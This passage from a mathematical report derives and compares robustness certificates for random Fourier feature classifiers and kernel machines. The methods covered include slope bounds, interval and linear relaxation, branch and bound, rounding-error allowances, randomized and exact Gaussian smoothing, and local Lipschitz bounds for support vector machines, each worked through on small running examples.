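A trained Laplacian kernel machine still has a finite slope, because it is a finite sum of terms $\alpha_jk(x,x_j)$ that each change by at most $|\alpha_j|$ per unit of distance. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore at most $\sum_j|\alpha_j|$. The feature map's infinite constant means only that no single Lipschitz constant holds for all functions of norm 1. For the 10,000 points with coefficients of $\pm1$, the bound $\sum_j|\alpha_j|$ certifies a radius of $1/10{,}000$, which is twice the RKHS radius but still very small.

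For the Laplacian kernel, the sampled model has a weaker certificate than the kernel machine it approximates. The largest absolute value among $N$ independent Cauchy numbers has a median of about $0.92N$. With 784 coordinates and 5,000 frequencies, $W$ has 3.92 million entries, and the largest is typically around 3.6 million in absolute value. The spectral norm is at least as large as any entry, so the Lipschitz constant $\|W\|/\sqrt D$ of the paired map is typically at least 51,000. With 20,000 frequencies, it is typically at least 102,000. Adding frequencies improves the Gaussian certificate but weakens the Laplacian one, because the Laplacian slope bound grows like $\sqrt D$.

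The term-by-term sum is less affected by such large frequencies. If all weights have the same size and their total stays fixed, the sum grows only like the logarithm of $D$, because even an enormous frequency is multiplied only by its own small weight. If training gives the fastest waves unusually small weights, the term-by-term and row-scaled bounds both tighten, while the product $\|a\|\|W\|$ does not.

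One way to avoid this problem is to use a smoother kernel. van Waarde and Sepulchre list a "scaled Laplacian" kernel, $(1+\|u-v\|)e^{-\|u-v\|}$, as nonexpansive. This is the Matérn kernel with $\nu=3/2$, which has a rounded peak. The ordinary Laplacian kernel is not nonexpansive. The Matérn kernel's frequencies still have fairly heavy tails, so $\|W\|/\sqrt D$ approaches its limit more slowly than for the Gaussian kernel.

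For a Laplacian model that is already trained, the better remedy is to replace slope bounds on the fast waves with bounds on the score over the whole perturbation set. Unlike slope bounds, these can use the fact that a wave with weight $a_i$ changes the score by at most $2|a_i|$, even if its frequency is 3.6 million.

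## Certificates from bounding the score over the whole perturbation set

A slope bound is calculated as if every cosine kept falling at its steepest rate all the way to the edge of the ball, although a cosine rises again after its trough. Verifiers for neural networks avoid this by propagating input bounds layer by layer to bound the score over the whole perturbation set. In a random Fourier feature classifier, the cosine is the only non-linear step.

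### Interval arithmetic

The simplest such method bounds each quantity separately. If every input coordinate can change by up to $\varepsilon$, the phase $w_i\cdot x+b_i$ changes by at most $h_i=\varepsilon\|w_i\|_1$. For a Euclidean ball of radius $r$, the limit is $h_i=r\|w_i\|_2$.

The next step is to find the lowest value of each wave on its range. Adding $\pi$ to the phase of a wave flips its sign, so one can take all weights to be positive. Let $\theta_i$ be the distance from the phase at $x_0$ to the nearest crest of the cosine, a number between 0 and $\pi$. If $\theta_i+h_i$ is below $\pi$, the lowest value is $\cos(\theta_i+h_i)$, at the end of the range farther from the crest. Otherwise the range contains a trough and the lowest value is $-1$. Adding up the waves gives

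$$f(x)\ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^{D}|a_i|\cos\big(\min(\pi,\ \theta_i+h_i)\big).$$

The right side falls as the radius grows, so bisection finds the largest radius at which it is positive. After one multiplication by $W$, each bisection step requires computing only $D$ cosines.

In the running example, the phases of the three waves at $(0.5,0)$ are 0.5, 0 and 1.5 from a crest, and a perturbation of maximum norm $\varepsilon$ moves them by up to $\varepsilon$, $2\varepsilon$ and $7\varepsilon$. The third wave reaches its trough at $\varepsilon\approx0.235$ and doesn't lower the bound any further after that. At $\varepsilon=0.877$ the bound is $0.1926-0.0911-0.1=0.0015$, and it reaches zero just before $\varepsilon=0.878$.

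The certified radius is therefore 0.877 in the maximum norm. The term-by-term slope bound gave 0.512, and the nearest sign change is about 0.923 away. A Euclidean ball fits inside the maximum-norm ball of the same radius, so 0.877 is also a valid Euclidean radius, larger than the 0.783 certified by the best slope or curvature bound. The interval bound always certifies at least as large a radius as the term-by-term slope bound, because a cosine falls by at most $h_i$ when its phase moves by $h_i$.

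It also combines well with the spectral slope bounds. Set the fast waves to their lowest possible value and apply a slope bound only to the slow ones. If $f_s$ is the slow part of the score and $L_s$ its Lipschitz constant, the certified radius is

$$r=\frac{f_s(x_0)-\sum_{\text{fast}}|a_i|}{L_s}.$$

Treating only the third wave of the example as fast gives $(1.3775-0.1)/\sqrt2$, or 0.903. Any division into fast and slow waves is valid, so we can sort the waves by the length of $w_i$ and try several cutoffs. Dividing the waves this way gives the natural certificate for a Laplacian model.

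### Where intervals fail

Intervals do much worse for images. With 784 pixels between 0 and 1 and a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 5, each entry of a frequency has standard deviation 0.2 and average absolute value 0.16, so the 1-norm of a typical frequency is near 125. If each pixel can change by $\pi/125\approx0.025$, about 6 of 255 grey levels, a typical phase can range over the full circle. Practically every wave can then take any value between $-1$ and 1, so the bound is close to $-\sum_i|a_i|$ for every image.

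The interval bound stops certifying long before that point. Suppose the model has 5,000 waves of equal weight, the score is a tenth of $\sum_i|a_i|$, and the phases are otherwise spread evenly around the circle. The bound then reaches zero when $h_i$ is about 0.157, which corresponds to a perturbation of 0.0012 per pixel (a third of a grey level) or a Euclidean radius of 0.028. For the same model and score, the slope bound $\|a\|\|W\|$ certifies a Euclidean radius of about 0.36.

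The interval bound is so small because it uses a separate worst-case perturbation for each wave, and no single perturbation in 784 dimensions can be the worst case for all 5,000 waves. In the simplest case, the two waves $\sin t$ and $-\sin t$ sum to zero everywhere, but interval arithmetic gives their sum a lower bound of $-0.96$ on the range from $-0.5$ to $0.5$.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps part of this dependence. Instead of a lowest value, it places a straight line below each cosine on its range:

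$$\cos(t_i+s)\ \ge\ m_i s+c_i\qquad\text{for } |s|\le h_i,$$

where $t_i$ is the phase at $x_0$ and $s=w_i\cdot\delta$ is the change caused by the perturbation $\delta$. The sum of the lines is a linear function of $\delta$, and its minimum over a Euclidean ball has a closed form:

$$f(x_0+\delta)\ \ge\ \sum_i|a_i|c_i\;-\;r\,\Big\|\sum_i|a_i|m_iw_i\Big\|.$$

Slopes with opposite effects now cancel inside the norm. For the two cancelling sines, lines of slope 1 and $-1$ give a lower bound of $-0.041$. If the perturbation is measured in a different norm, only the last term changes, and it uses the corresponding dual norm. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying neural controllers, notes this for this family of methods. Setting every slope to zero recovers the interval bound.

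Any slope $m_i$ gives a valid line if the offset $c_i$ is low enough. For a cosine, the best offset is the minimum of $\cos(t_i+s)-m_is$ over the range. This minimum lies either at an end of the range or at a point where the cosine has slope $m_i$, and the arcsine gives all such points. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, prove this rule for any activation function whose derivative one can invert. A program can therefore adjust all the slopes by gradient descent to raise the final bound, recomputing the offsets at every step, without risking a false certificate. They also show that slopes steeper or flatter than those of the function's convex hull on the range need not be considered.

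Shi, Jin and colleagues derived a relaxation specifically for the sine in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024). It uses the chord between the ends of the range if it stays on the correct side of the curve. Otherwise it uses a tangent line and adjusts the point of contact by gradient descent. Since $\cos t=\sin(t+\pi/2)$, the same relaxation works for random Fourier features.

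The table compares Euclidean radii for the running example with estimates for the image model above. The second-order estimate again assumes random signs in the gradient.

| Certificate | Running example | Image-sized estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Slope bound (row-scaled) | 0.715 | 0.36 |
| Gradient and curvature | 0.628 | 1.0 |
| Intervals | 0.877 | 0.03 |
| Best possible lines, one per wave | 0.883 | at most 0.15 |

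The ranking reverses as the number of inputs grows. Near a crest, the gap between the cosine and a line that bounds it from below grows with $h_i^2$, and these gaps add up because each wave has its own line. For small radii, their sum is governed by $\sum_i|a_i|\|w_i\|^2$, which is the sum of all eigenvalues of $W^\top\mathrm{diag}(|a|)W$. The second-order certificate uses only the largest eigenvalue. In the image model, the sum of the eigenvalues is about 400 times the largest one.

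For a wide model on images, the closed formulas are the better place to start, even though they are much simpler than a neural-network verifier. The verifier is more useful for models with few inputs or few waves, and unlike the formulas, it can produce tighter bounds with more computing time.

### Branch and bound

If the lines are too loose, branch and bound splits the range of a wave in two and fits new lines to each half. Each half is a separate subproblem with a tighter bound. The input is certified once every subproblem has a positive lower bound, and subproblems that fail can be split again.

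In the example, the second wave is at its crest, so its phase ranges from $-2r$ to $2r$ and the cosine is equally low at both ends. The best single lower-bounding line is therefore horizontal, which is no better than an interval bound. Splitting at the crest allows a sloping chord on each side. With the first wave also replaced by its chord and the third set to $-0.1$, the lower bound on the score stays positive on both halves up to a Euclidean radius of 1.035, compared with 0.883 without the split. The true distance is 1.305.

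Most branch-and-bound verifiers are for ReLU networks, where the only sensible place to split is the kink at zero. GenBaB, a framework by Shi and colleagues, extends the method to general non-linear functions. It is part of $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, a verifier that won the international neural-network verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025. GenBaB first tries linear relaxation alone. If that fails, it keeps a pool of subproblems, takes some out, splits one neuron's range in each, and returns the ones it still cannot verify to the pool. It also uses Lagrange multipliers to include the split in the new bound as a constraint on the input.

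How well this works depends on where to split and which neuron to split. Before processing any test input, GenBaB computes good splitting points by minimising the area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. It stores these points in a table, which took 112 seconds to compute for a sine network. To choose a neuron, GenBaB estimates the gain from splitting each candidate using linear bounds on each neuron saved from the initial attempt, because recomputing the full bound for every candidate would take too long.

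Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on adversarially trained sine networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with a perturbation of $1/255$ per colour value. They removed test images that plain linear relaxation could already verify and those for which an attack succeeded, then kept up to 100 of the rest. The time limit was 300 seconds per image.

| Sine network | Optimised lines only | Simple branching | GenBaB |
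|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 100 neurons | 4 | 9 | 60 |
| 4 layers of 200 neurons | 2 | 8 | 35 |
| 4 layers of 500 neurons | 4 | 7 | 22 |

Simple branching always splits in the middle and picks neurons by a rule adapted from ReLU networks. Replacing only the rule for picking neurons raised the count for the smallest network from 9 to 56, so most of the gain came from choosing better neurons. Adding the precomputed splitting points raised the count to 60.

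The selection removed both the easy images and the impossible ones, so these counts are not certified accuracies, but they do show that sines are hard to relax. Without branching, optimised lines verified 4 of 100 images for the sine network, compared with 28 for a sigmoid network and 44 for a GELU network of the same size. At larger perturbations, branching raised the count for the smallest sine network from 11 to 65 at $2/255$ and from 2 to 22 at $8/255$.

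How much of this carries over to random Fourier features is uncertain. Having a single hidden layer helps, because the phase ranges are exact, whereas in a deep network they are themselves bounds that loosen from layer to layer. Width is the greater problem. GenBaB's count fell from 60 to 22 as the layers grew from 100 to 500 neurons, and a random feature model often has thousands of features. If 5,000 features each add a little slack to the bound on the score, splitting one of them removes very little of the total.

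Anyone who tries it should also subtract multiples of $2\pi$ from the phases so that they lie near zero at the input, because the table of splitting points covers only ranges between $-5$ and $5$.

Later work has improved the lines but added little evidence on periodic functions. Kern and colleagues verified 86 of 100 MNIST images for a network with the activation $x\tanh x$, while $\alpha$-CROWN, the part of the same verifier that optimises the lines, verified 9. $\alpha$-CROWN has no special relaxation for that function and builds one from simpler pieces. It does have one for GELU, and there it verified 70 images to Kern and colleagues' 75. The sine also has its own relaxation, so the gain would probably be small there too. None of the nine activation functions in their experiments is periodic, so the GenBaB results remain the closest test of network verifiers on random Fourier feature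 classifiers.

### How hard is an exact answer?

The NP-completeness result for ReLU networks does not cover cosines, but a short argument shows that sums of cosines are no easier in the worst case. It uses the maximum cut problem, a standard NP-hard problem that asks how to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Give each node $i$ an input coordinate $x_i$ between 0 and $\pi$, let $\Delta$ be the largest number of edges at any node, and consider

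$$g(x)=\sum_{\text{edges }(i,j)}\cos(x_i-x_j)\;-\;2\Delta\sum_i\cos(2x_i).$$

The second sum is strong enough that the score is lowest at a point where every $x_i$ is 0 or $\pi$. An edge then contributes $-1$ if its ends have different values and $+1$ if they have the same value, so the lowest score corresponds to the largest cut. With a suitable intercept, the score is positive on the whole box exactly when no cut reaches a given size. A verifier that always checked this condition correctly and quickly could therefore be used to solve the maximum cut problem quickly.

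This argument uses hand-picked frequencies and a large box, with a radius of $\pi/2$ in every coordinate, so it does not show that a typical model with random frequencies is hard to verify at a small radius. That question appears to be open.

A complete verifier for cosines also needs a tolerance. If the lowest score in the ball is exactly zero, the bounds approach zero as the pieces shrink, without determining whether the prediction is robust. A practical verifier therefore guarantees an answer only when the minimum is at least a tolerance $\tau$ away from zero.

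The cost of that promise depends mainly on the number of inputs $d$. Suppose one cuts the perturbation box into small equal boxes and applies interval arithmetic to each. The error in each box is at most $\tau$ if the number of boxes is

$$\left(\frac{2\varepsilon\sum_i|a_i|\|w_i\|_1}{\tau}\right)^{d}.$$

In the running example, with $\varepsilon=0.9$ and $\tau=0.01$, this comes to $486^2$, or about 236,000 boxes. A computer can check them in well under a minute, and branch and bound needs far fewer because it splits only where the bound fails. Curvature bounds also reduce the count, since their error shrinks with the square of the box size. But splitting the input, as branch-and-bound certifiers for Gaussian processes do, is practical only for a handful of input dimensions. For 784 pixels, it is as infeasible as a grid search.

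### Rounding errors

Rounding can make certificates false, as Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They searched for inputs on which a complete verifier's robustness claims were wrong, and constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

Both the verifier and the classifier are subject to rounding error. The verifier's bounds are valid for the real-valued model if it rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, including the endpoints used to decide whether a range contains a trough. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, accept that a tool may be sound only for such an idealised model, provided that this limitation is explicit.

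The deployed classifier needs a separate argument, because floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions. Szász and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic covers the deployed output if it uses the same order, precision and rounding rules as the classifier. They also showed that this guarantee can fail if the order is unknown or varies from run to run, as it can on a graphics processor. They suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

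For a model with one hidden layer, a standard error bound for sums avoids this problem. The bound holds for every order of addition and depends only on the number of terms, the precision and the sum of the absolute values. With 784 pixels between 0 and 1 and a frequency of 1-norm 125, single precision shifts a phase by at most about 0.006. Adding up 5,000 waves contributes much less, so the total error in the score is at most about $0.0062\sum_i|a_i|$. A certificate is valid for the deployed model if its lower bound exceeds this amount.

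In the image model above, where the score was a tenth of $\sum_i|a_i|$, the allowance is about 6% of the score. In double precision, it is a negligible amount, around $10^{-11}\sum_i|a_i|$. The reduced-precision modes of some graphics processors need a larger allowance. The networks that Szász and colleagues built to fool verifiers would fail this test because their detectors rely on weights as large as $2^{24}$, which make the error bound very large. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for slope certificates.

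Laplacian models are again the exception. Near 3.6 million, the typical size of the largest frequency entry in the earlier example, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 0.25 apart. If that entry multiplies a fully bright pixel, rounding the phase once can shift it by 0.125 radians, and rounding in the earlier additions can shift it further. The computed value of such a wave may therefore be far from its exact value. A certificate should instead use the wave's lowest possible value, $-|a_i|$, which is a valid lower bound whatever the rounding error in the phase.

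## Certificates from averaging over Gaussian noise

Fast waves weaken most of the certificates described so far because they add steep slopes even when their weights are small. Averaging a classifier over random noise in the input suppresses these waves. It also changes the model, so the certificate applies to the averaged classifier, called the smoothed model, rather than the trained one.

### Randomized smoothing

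Randomized smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues, works with any base classifier. The smoothed model predicts the class that the base classifier returns most often when independent Gaussian noise is added to each coordinate of the input. Papers on smoothing write $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the noise, but this report uses $s$ because $\sigma$ is the bandwidth.

Suppose there are two classes and the base classifier returns the more frequent one with probability $p$. The smoothed model's decision then cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

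$$r=s\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With more classes, the radius is $\tfrac s2\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the most frequent class and the runner-up.

The proof compares two distributions of noisy inputs, one centred on $x_0$ and one on the perturbed input $x_0+\delta$. The base classifier returns the predicted class with probability $p$ under the first distribution. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests, identifies which classifier with this property returns the predicted class least often under the second. The ratio of the two densities depends only on the position along $\delta$, so this worst-case classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$ and returns the other class on the far side. Under the second distribution, it returns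 the predicted class with probability $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|/s\big)$, which exceeds one half exactly when $\|\delta\|<s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

The bound is tight because this worst classifier exists, so no proof that uses only $p$ can certify a larger radius. If the base classifier is linear, the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. For other models, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true distance. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional classifier whose smoothed version never changes its decision, although the certified radius is arbitrarily close to zero.

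The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it applies to random Fourier feature classifiers without change. The difficulty is finding $p$. Cohen and colleagues sample 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most frequent class, then 100,000 fresh copies to compute a lower confidence bound on that class's probability. If the bound is at most one half, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it puts the bound into the radius formula. The resulting certificate is false with probability at most $\alpha$.

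Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all $n$ copies get the same class, the lower bound on $p$ is only $\alpha^{1/n}$. With 100,000 copies and $\alpha=0.001$, the radius is at most about $3.81s$ for any input.

In the running example with $s=0.5$, numerical integration over the plane gives $p\approx0.992$ at the input $(0.5,0)$, which implies a radius of about 1.20. Sampling 100,000 copies would typically certify a radius of about 1.18. This exceeds the best certificate so far for the original model, which was 1.035 with branching, but it holds for a different classifier.

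With random features, the sampling can reuse computation across inputs. The phases of a noisy input are $Wx_0+W\varepsilon+b$, and $W\varepsilon$ does not depend on $x_0$, so one can compute it once for all 100,000 noise vectors. Storing the result for 5,000 frequencies takes 2 gigabytes in single precision. Each certificate then needs half a billion cosines but no further matrix products with the noise. Each certificate still fails with probability at most $\alpha$, provided that nobody chose the inputs after seeing the noise. But reusing the noise makes the failures dependent, so false certificates may occur in clusters.

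Using the smoothed model also requires sampling, because nobody can evaluate its decision exactly. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close. With $s=0.25$, it abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 samples and on 1% with 10,000. An adversary who stays inside the certified radius cannot change the smoothed model's decision, but can make the vote so close that the procedure often abstains.

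### The exact average of a cosine

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, distinguish hard smoothing, which averages the decisions as above, from soft smoothing, which averages the scores and then takes the decision. They used soft smoothing to attack and train their networks, but certified the hard-smoothed classifier. Both averages are integrals over the whole input space, which one can only estimate for a neural network, but the average score of a sum of cosines has a simple formula.

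Take one wave with phase $t=w\cdot x+b$ at the input. The noise changes the phase by $w\cdot\varepsilon$, a normal random number with mean zero and standard deviation $s\|w\|$. By the addition formula,

$$\cos(t+w\cdot\varepsilon)=\cos t\,\cos(w\cdot\varepsilon)-\sin t\,\sin(w\cdot\varepsilon).$$

The sine of the noise averages to zero by symmetry, and its cosine averages to $e^{-s^2\|w\|^2/2}$, a standard property of the normal distribution. The averaged score is therefore

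$$\bar f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{D}a_i\,e^{-s^2\|w_i\|^2/2}\cos(w_i\cdot x+b_i).$$

The smoothed model is also a random Fourier feature model, with the same frequencies and phases but smaller weights. A feature whose frequency has norm $\|w\|=1/s$ keeps 61% of its weight, while features at two and four times that norm keep 14% and 0.03%. Smoothing requires no sampling, so the certificate has no failure probability, and a prediction takes as much computation as before.

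Pan, Yan and colleagues (2017) prove the formula for cosine and sine features in *Prediction under Uncertainty in Sparse Spectrum Gaussian Processes* and use it in robotics to predict from uncertain inputs. It also appears in the group's earlier paper, *Adaptive Probabilistic Trajectory Optimization via Efficient Approximate Inference* (2016). Tompkins, Oliveira and Ramos (2020) use it in *Sparse Spectrum Warped Input Measures for Nonstationary Kernel Learning* to build kernels whose smoothness varies across the input space. *Mip-NeRF* (2021) uses it in image rendering to suppress frequencies too high for the region a pixel covers. None of these papers certifies a classifier, and there seems to be no published robustness certificate based on the formula.

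*Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks* (Campbell, Finlay and Oberman, 2020) presents the most closely related method, which applies to neural networks. It uses the fact that Gaussian averaging solves the heat equation, which describes how temperature differences even out over time. The method retrains a network in several steps so that it approximates its own Gaussian average, then certifies it with a single evaluation per input. However, a bound for the exact average does not certify the retrained network unless the approximation error is also bounded. Cosines avoid this problem because each wave keeps its shape under the heat equation and decays at a rate proportional to $\|w\|^2$, which gives exactly the factor above.

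The exact Gaussian kernel machine has a similar formula, in which averaging turns a kernel of bandwidth $\sigma$ into one of bandwidth $\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}$, times a constant that is the same for all training points. Smoothing the score is therefore equivalent to widening the kernel while keeping the coefficients.

### Two deterministic certificates for the averaged score

Since $\bar f$ is a random feature model, every certificate from the two previous sections applies to it. The simplest divides the averaged score by the term-by-term slope bound,

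$$r=\frac{\bar f(x_0)}{\sum_i|a_i|\,\|w_i\|\,e^{-s^2\|w_i\|^2/2}}.$$

A second certificate comes from smoothing theory. If a function takes values between 0 and 1 and $\bar h$ is its Gaussian average, then $\Phi^{-1}(\bar h)$ has Lipschitz constant at most $1/s$. Cohen and colleagues' theorem is the special case in which the function is 1 where the base classifier returns a given class and 0 elsewhere. The general version works for any bounded score, and *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) recently applied it to the similarity between a network's internal features for clean and noisy inputs. A score confined to $[-B,B]$ fits once one adds $B$ and divides by $2B$, and the certified radius is

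$$r=s\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(\frac12+\frac{\bar f(x_0)}{2B}\Big).$$

For a sum of cosines, $B=\sum_i|a_i|$.

In the running example with $s=0.5$, the three waves keep 88%, 61% and 4% of their weights. The averaged score at $(0.5,0)$ is 1.078 and the slope bound is 1.511, so the first certificate gives a radius of 0.713. With $B=1.6$, the second gives 0.490. A weaker bound by Campbell and colleagues replaces $\Phi^{-1}$ with a straight line and gives 0.422.

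| Certificate in the running example | Original model | Averaged score, $s=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Term-by-term slope bound | 0.553 | 0.713 |
| Slope bound with the third wave set to its minimum | 0.903 | 1.002 |
| Smoothing bound for a bounded score | none | 0.490 |
| Distance to the nearest sign change | 1.305 | 1.326 |

Averaging moved the decision boundary only slightly further from this input. The certified distance grew mostly because averaging shrinks the steep third wave, which brings the certified distance closer to the true distance.

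The slope bound's advantage here holds for any set of frequencies, provided $u=\bar f(x_0)/B$ is below about 0.83. The damped slope $\|w\|e^{-s^2\|w\|^2/2}$ is largest at $\|w\|=1/s$, where it equals $0.607/s$. The slope of the averaged score is therefore at most $0.607B/s$, so the slope certificate is at least $1.649\,su$. The smoothing bound is about $1.253\,su$ for small scores and grows faster as $u$ approaches 1. The two expressions cross at $u\approx0.83$.

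A slightly longer argument removes the exception. The score can only exceed $0.83B$ if the waves keep at least 83% of their weight on average, and such slow waves are much less steep than $0.607/s$. For a wave that keeps a fraction $d$ of its weight, the damped slope is $d\sqrt{-2\ln d}/s$. This function is concave in $d$ and falls once $d$ exceeds 0.61, so for $u\ge0.61$ the slope certificate is at least

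$$r\ \ge\ \frac{s}{\sqrt{-2\ln u}}.$$

At $u=0.9$ the slope bound is $2.18s$ and the smoothing bound is $1.64s$, and the slope bound remains larger up to $u=1$. So with $B=\sum_i|a_i|$, the smoothing bound is never better for an averaged sum of cosines. A smaller $B$ would improve it, but $B$ cannot be reduced for a model with random frequencies and no intercept, because the model's score comes arbitrarily close to $\pm\sum_i|a_i|$ somewhere in the input space.

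The smoothing bound is large only when the score stays near its limits, and a sum of thousands of cosines rarely does. A hard decision is always at one of its limits, which is why the majority vote had a radius of 1.20 in the example. A compromise is to pass the score through a function that flattens large values, such as a sigmoid, before averaging. This would probably enlarge the smoothing bound, but the exact formula would no longer apply, so one would have to sample again. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) notes that repeated sampling gives high-probability bounds on such averages too.

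### Why averaging the score does little for images

In the image-sized model from the previous section, with 784 pixels and a bandwidth of 5, the random frequencies all have nearly the same length, about 5.6 with a standard deviation of 2.5%. Noise of $s=0.25$ therefore multiplies every weight by roughly the same factor, 0.375 give or take 5%, and the averaged score is almost a scaled copy of the original. Because the score and its slope shrink together, the radius from $\|a\|\|W\|$ stays at about 0.36. The kernel formula gives the same result, since the bandwidth grows only from 5 to 5.006.

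The smoothing bound is much worse in this model. Even at the best noise level, about 0.18, it certifies a radius of only 0.014.

With enough noise, a sampled model that approximated its kernel well before averaging no longer does so afterwards. At $s=2$, averaging would only widen the exact kernel machine's bandwidth to 5.39. In the sampled model, however, small differences in the lengths of the frequency vectors matter a great deal, because the damping depends exponentially on squared length. The slowest dozen or so of the 5,000 waves carry about half of the remaining weight. To smooth the kernel machine by this much, it is better to draw new frequencies for the wider kernel than to damp the old ones.

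The majority vote does better on this model. If the waves have random signs, as in the earlier estimate for the curvature certificate, the score under noise of 0.25 averages about four standard deviations above zero. With 100,000 samples, Cohen and colleagues' procedure would certify a radius of about 0.9. Under the same assumption, the gradient-and-curvature certificate reached an estimated radius of 1.0 for the original model without sampling, so it is worth trying first.

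Exact averaging is more useful when the frequencies differ widely in length, as they do for the Laplacian kernel. With noise of standard deviation 0.001, a wave whose frequency vector has length 1,000 keeps 61% of its weight, while the wave with a frequency entry of 3.6 million keeps essentially none. The fast-and-slow certificate of the previous section had to subtract the full weight of every fast wave from the score. Averaging removes those waves from the model, so there is almost nothing to subtract.

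### The cost in accuracy

The original and averaged models can classify the same point differently. At $(1.42, 0.96)$ in the running example, the original score is $-0.045$ and the averaged score is $0.028$. A certificate for the averaged model therefore does not apply to deployed software that still uses the original weights. Accuracy and certified accuracy must both refer to the averaged model.

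The noise level $s$ must also be the same for all inputs, because each value of $s$ defines a different classifier. If we chose the $s$ that gives the largest radius for each input, a perturbed input might get a different $s$ from the original, and the certificate would not apply to the classifier used there.

Raising $s$ can enlarge the certificate while making the model worse. At $s=2$ the averaged score in the example is almost exactly a multiple of $\cos(x_1)$, because the other two waves have practically vanished. The term-by-term certificate rises to 0.876, but the true distance to the boundary falls from 1.326 to about 1.07, and the classifier's output barely depends on the second coordinate. Damping removes any detail of the decision boundary that is finer than the noise, whether it came from overfitting or from a real distinction between classes.

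Averaging leaves an intercept unchanged, because its frequency is zero, but shrinks every other term. In the image-sized model at $s=0.25$, the cosines lose more than 60% of their size, which shifts decisions towards the class that the intercept favours. With several classes, the same applies to the differences between their intercepts. Refitting the intercept on the damped features corrects this and takes little extra work, but it must be done before certification.

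The accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet networks on unaltered images fell from the 67% mentioned earlier, with noise of 0.25, to 57% with 0.5 and 44% with 1.0. These networks were trained on noisy images. A classifier trained only on clean images can do worse, since noisy images look very different from its training data. There seem to be no published accuracy figures for damped random feature classifiers, and the ImageNet figures are a poor guide because they concern majority votes. Anyone with a trained model can measure the loss of accuracy directly. Each noise level requires new weights, which take one multiplication per wave, and one pass over a validation set.

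## Certificates for support vector machines and other exact kernel classifiers

Certified radii based on the RKHS norm can be so small because the norm depends on every training point, even those with no influence at the input. The methods below use only the classifier's behaviour near the input.

A kernel machine with three bumps, one per training point, will serve as an example. It has one input coordinate and a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1:

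$$f(x)=k(x,0)-k(x,3)-k(x,-3).$$

At $x_0=0$ the score is 0.978, and it changes sign just short of 1.5 on either side. The angle form of the RKHS-norm certificate gives a radius of 0.62.

### Dividing the margin by a local slope

Hein and Andriushchenko proved a theorem that applies to any classifier with continuously differentiable class scores $f_1,\dots,f_K$. Let $c$ be the predicted class, and measure perturbations in the $p$-norm, with $1/p+1/q=1$. For each rival class $j$, define

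$$L_j(R)=\max_{\|y-x_0\|_p\le R}\|\nabla f_c(y)-\nabla f_j(y)\|_q.$$

This is the local cross-Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the difference between the two scores within distance $R$ of the input. The decision cannot change within the radius

$$r=\max_{R>0}\ \min\Big\{R,\ \min_{j\ne c}\frac{f_c(x_0)-f_j(x_0)}{L_j(R)}\Big\}.$$

For class $j$ to overtake class $c$, the difference between their scores must fall by its full initial value between $x_0$ and the perturbed input. Along a straight line, the total fall is the integral of the slope. By Hölder's inequality, it is at most $L_j(R)$ times the length of the line, as long as the line stays in the ball of radius $R$. This bound may not hold outside the ball, so the certified radius cannot exceed $R$. A larger ball raises this cap but may also contain steeper slopes, so bisection is used to find the $R$ that gives the largest certified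 radius.

For a linear classifier, the slope is the same everywhere, so the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. For other classifiers, Hein and Andriushchenko argue that a local Lipschitz constant suits robust models much better than a global one. An ideal robust classifier is nearly flat within each class and steep between classes, and a global constant reflects only the steep parts.

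What remains is to bound $L_j(R)$. For a Gaussian kernel, write $\beta_r$ for the difference between the two classes' coefficients at training point $x_r$. The squared slope at $y$ is then

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^4}\sum_{r,s}\beta_r\beta_s\,\langle y-x_r,\,y-x_s\rangle\,k(y,x_r)\,k(y,x_s).$$

Hein and Andriushchenko bound this sum one pair of training points at a time. For each pair, they compute the range of the inner product over the ball and, separately, the range of the product of the two kernel values. They combine the endpoints that make the term largest. In the example, this bound certifies a radius of 0.82. With the exact value of $L_j(R)$, the theorem would certify 1.07.

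The pairwise bound is loose mainly because it uses a separate worst-case point $y$ for each pair, although the adversary can choose only one point for all pairs. Hein and Andriushchenko acknowledge this and leave better bounds to future work. The bound is also loose within each pair because it bounds the inner product and the kernel values separately, although the inner product may be largest where the kernel values are smallest. For the central bump paired with itself, the term is $y^2e^{-y^2}$, but bounding the two factors separately allows it to reach $R^2$.

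The second loss is easy to avoid. Let $u$ be the distance from $y$ to the midpoint of the two training points, and $e$ half the distance between them. The inner product is $u^2-e^2$ and the product of the kernel values is $\exp(-(u^2+e^2)/\sigma^2)$, so the term depends only on $u$ for a given pair. Its extremes lie at the ends of the range of $u$ or at $u^2=e^2+\sigma^2$. Bounding each pair exactly this way raises the radius in the example to 0.93.

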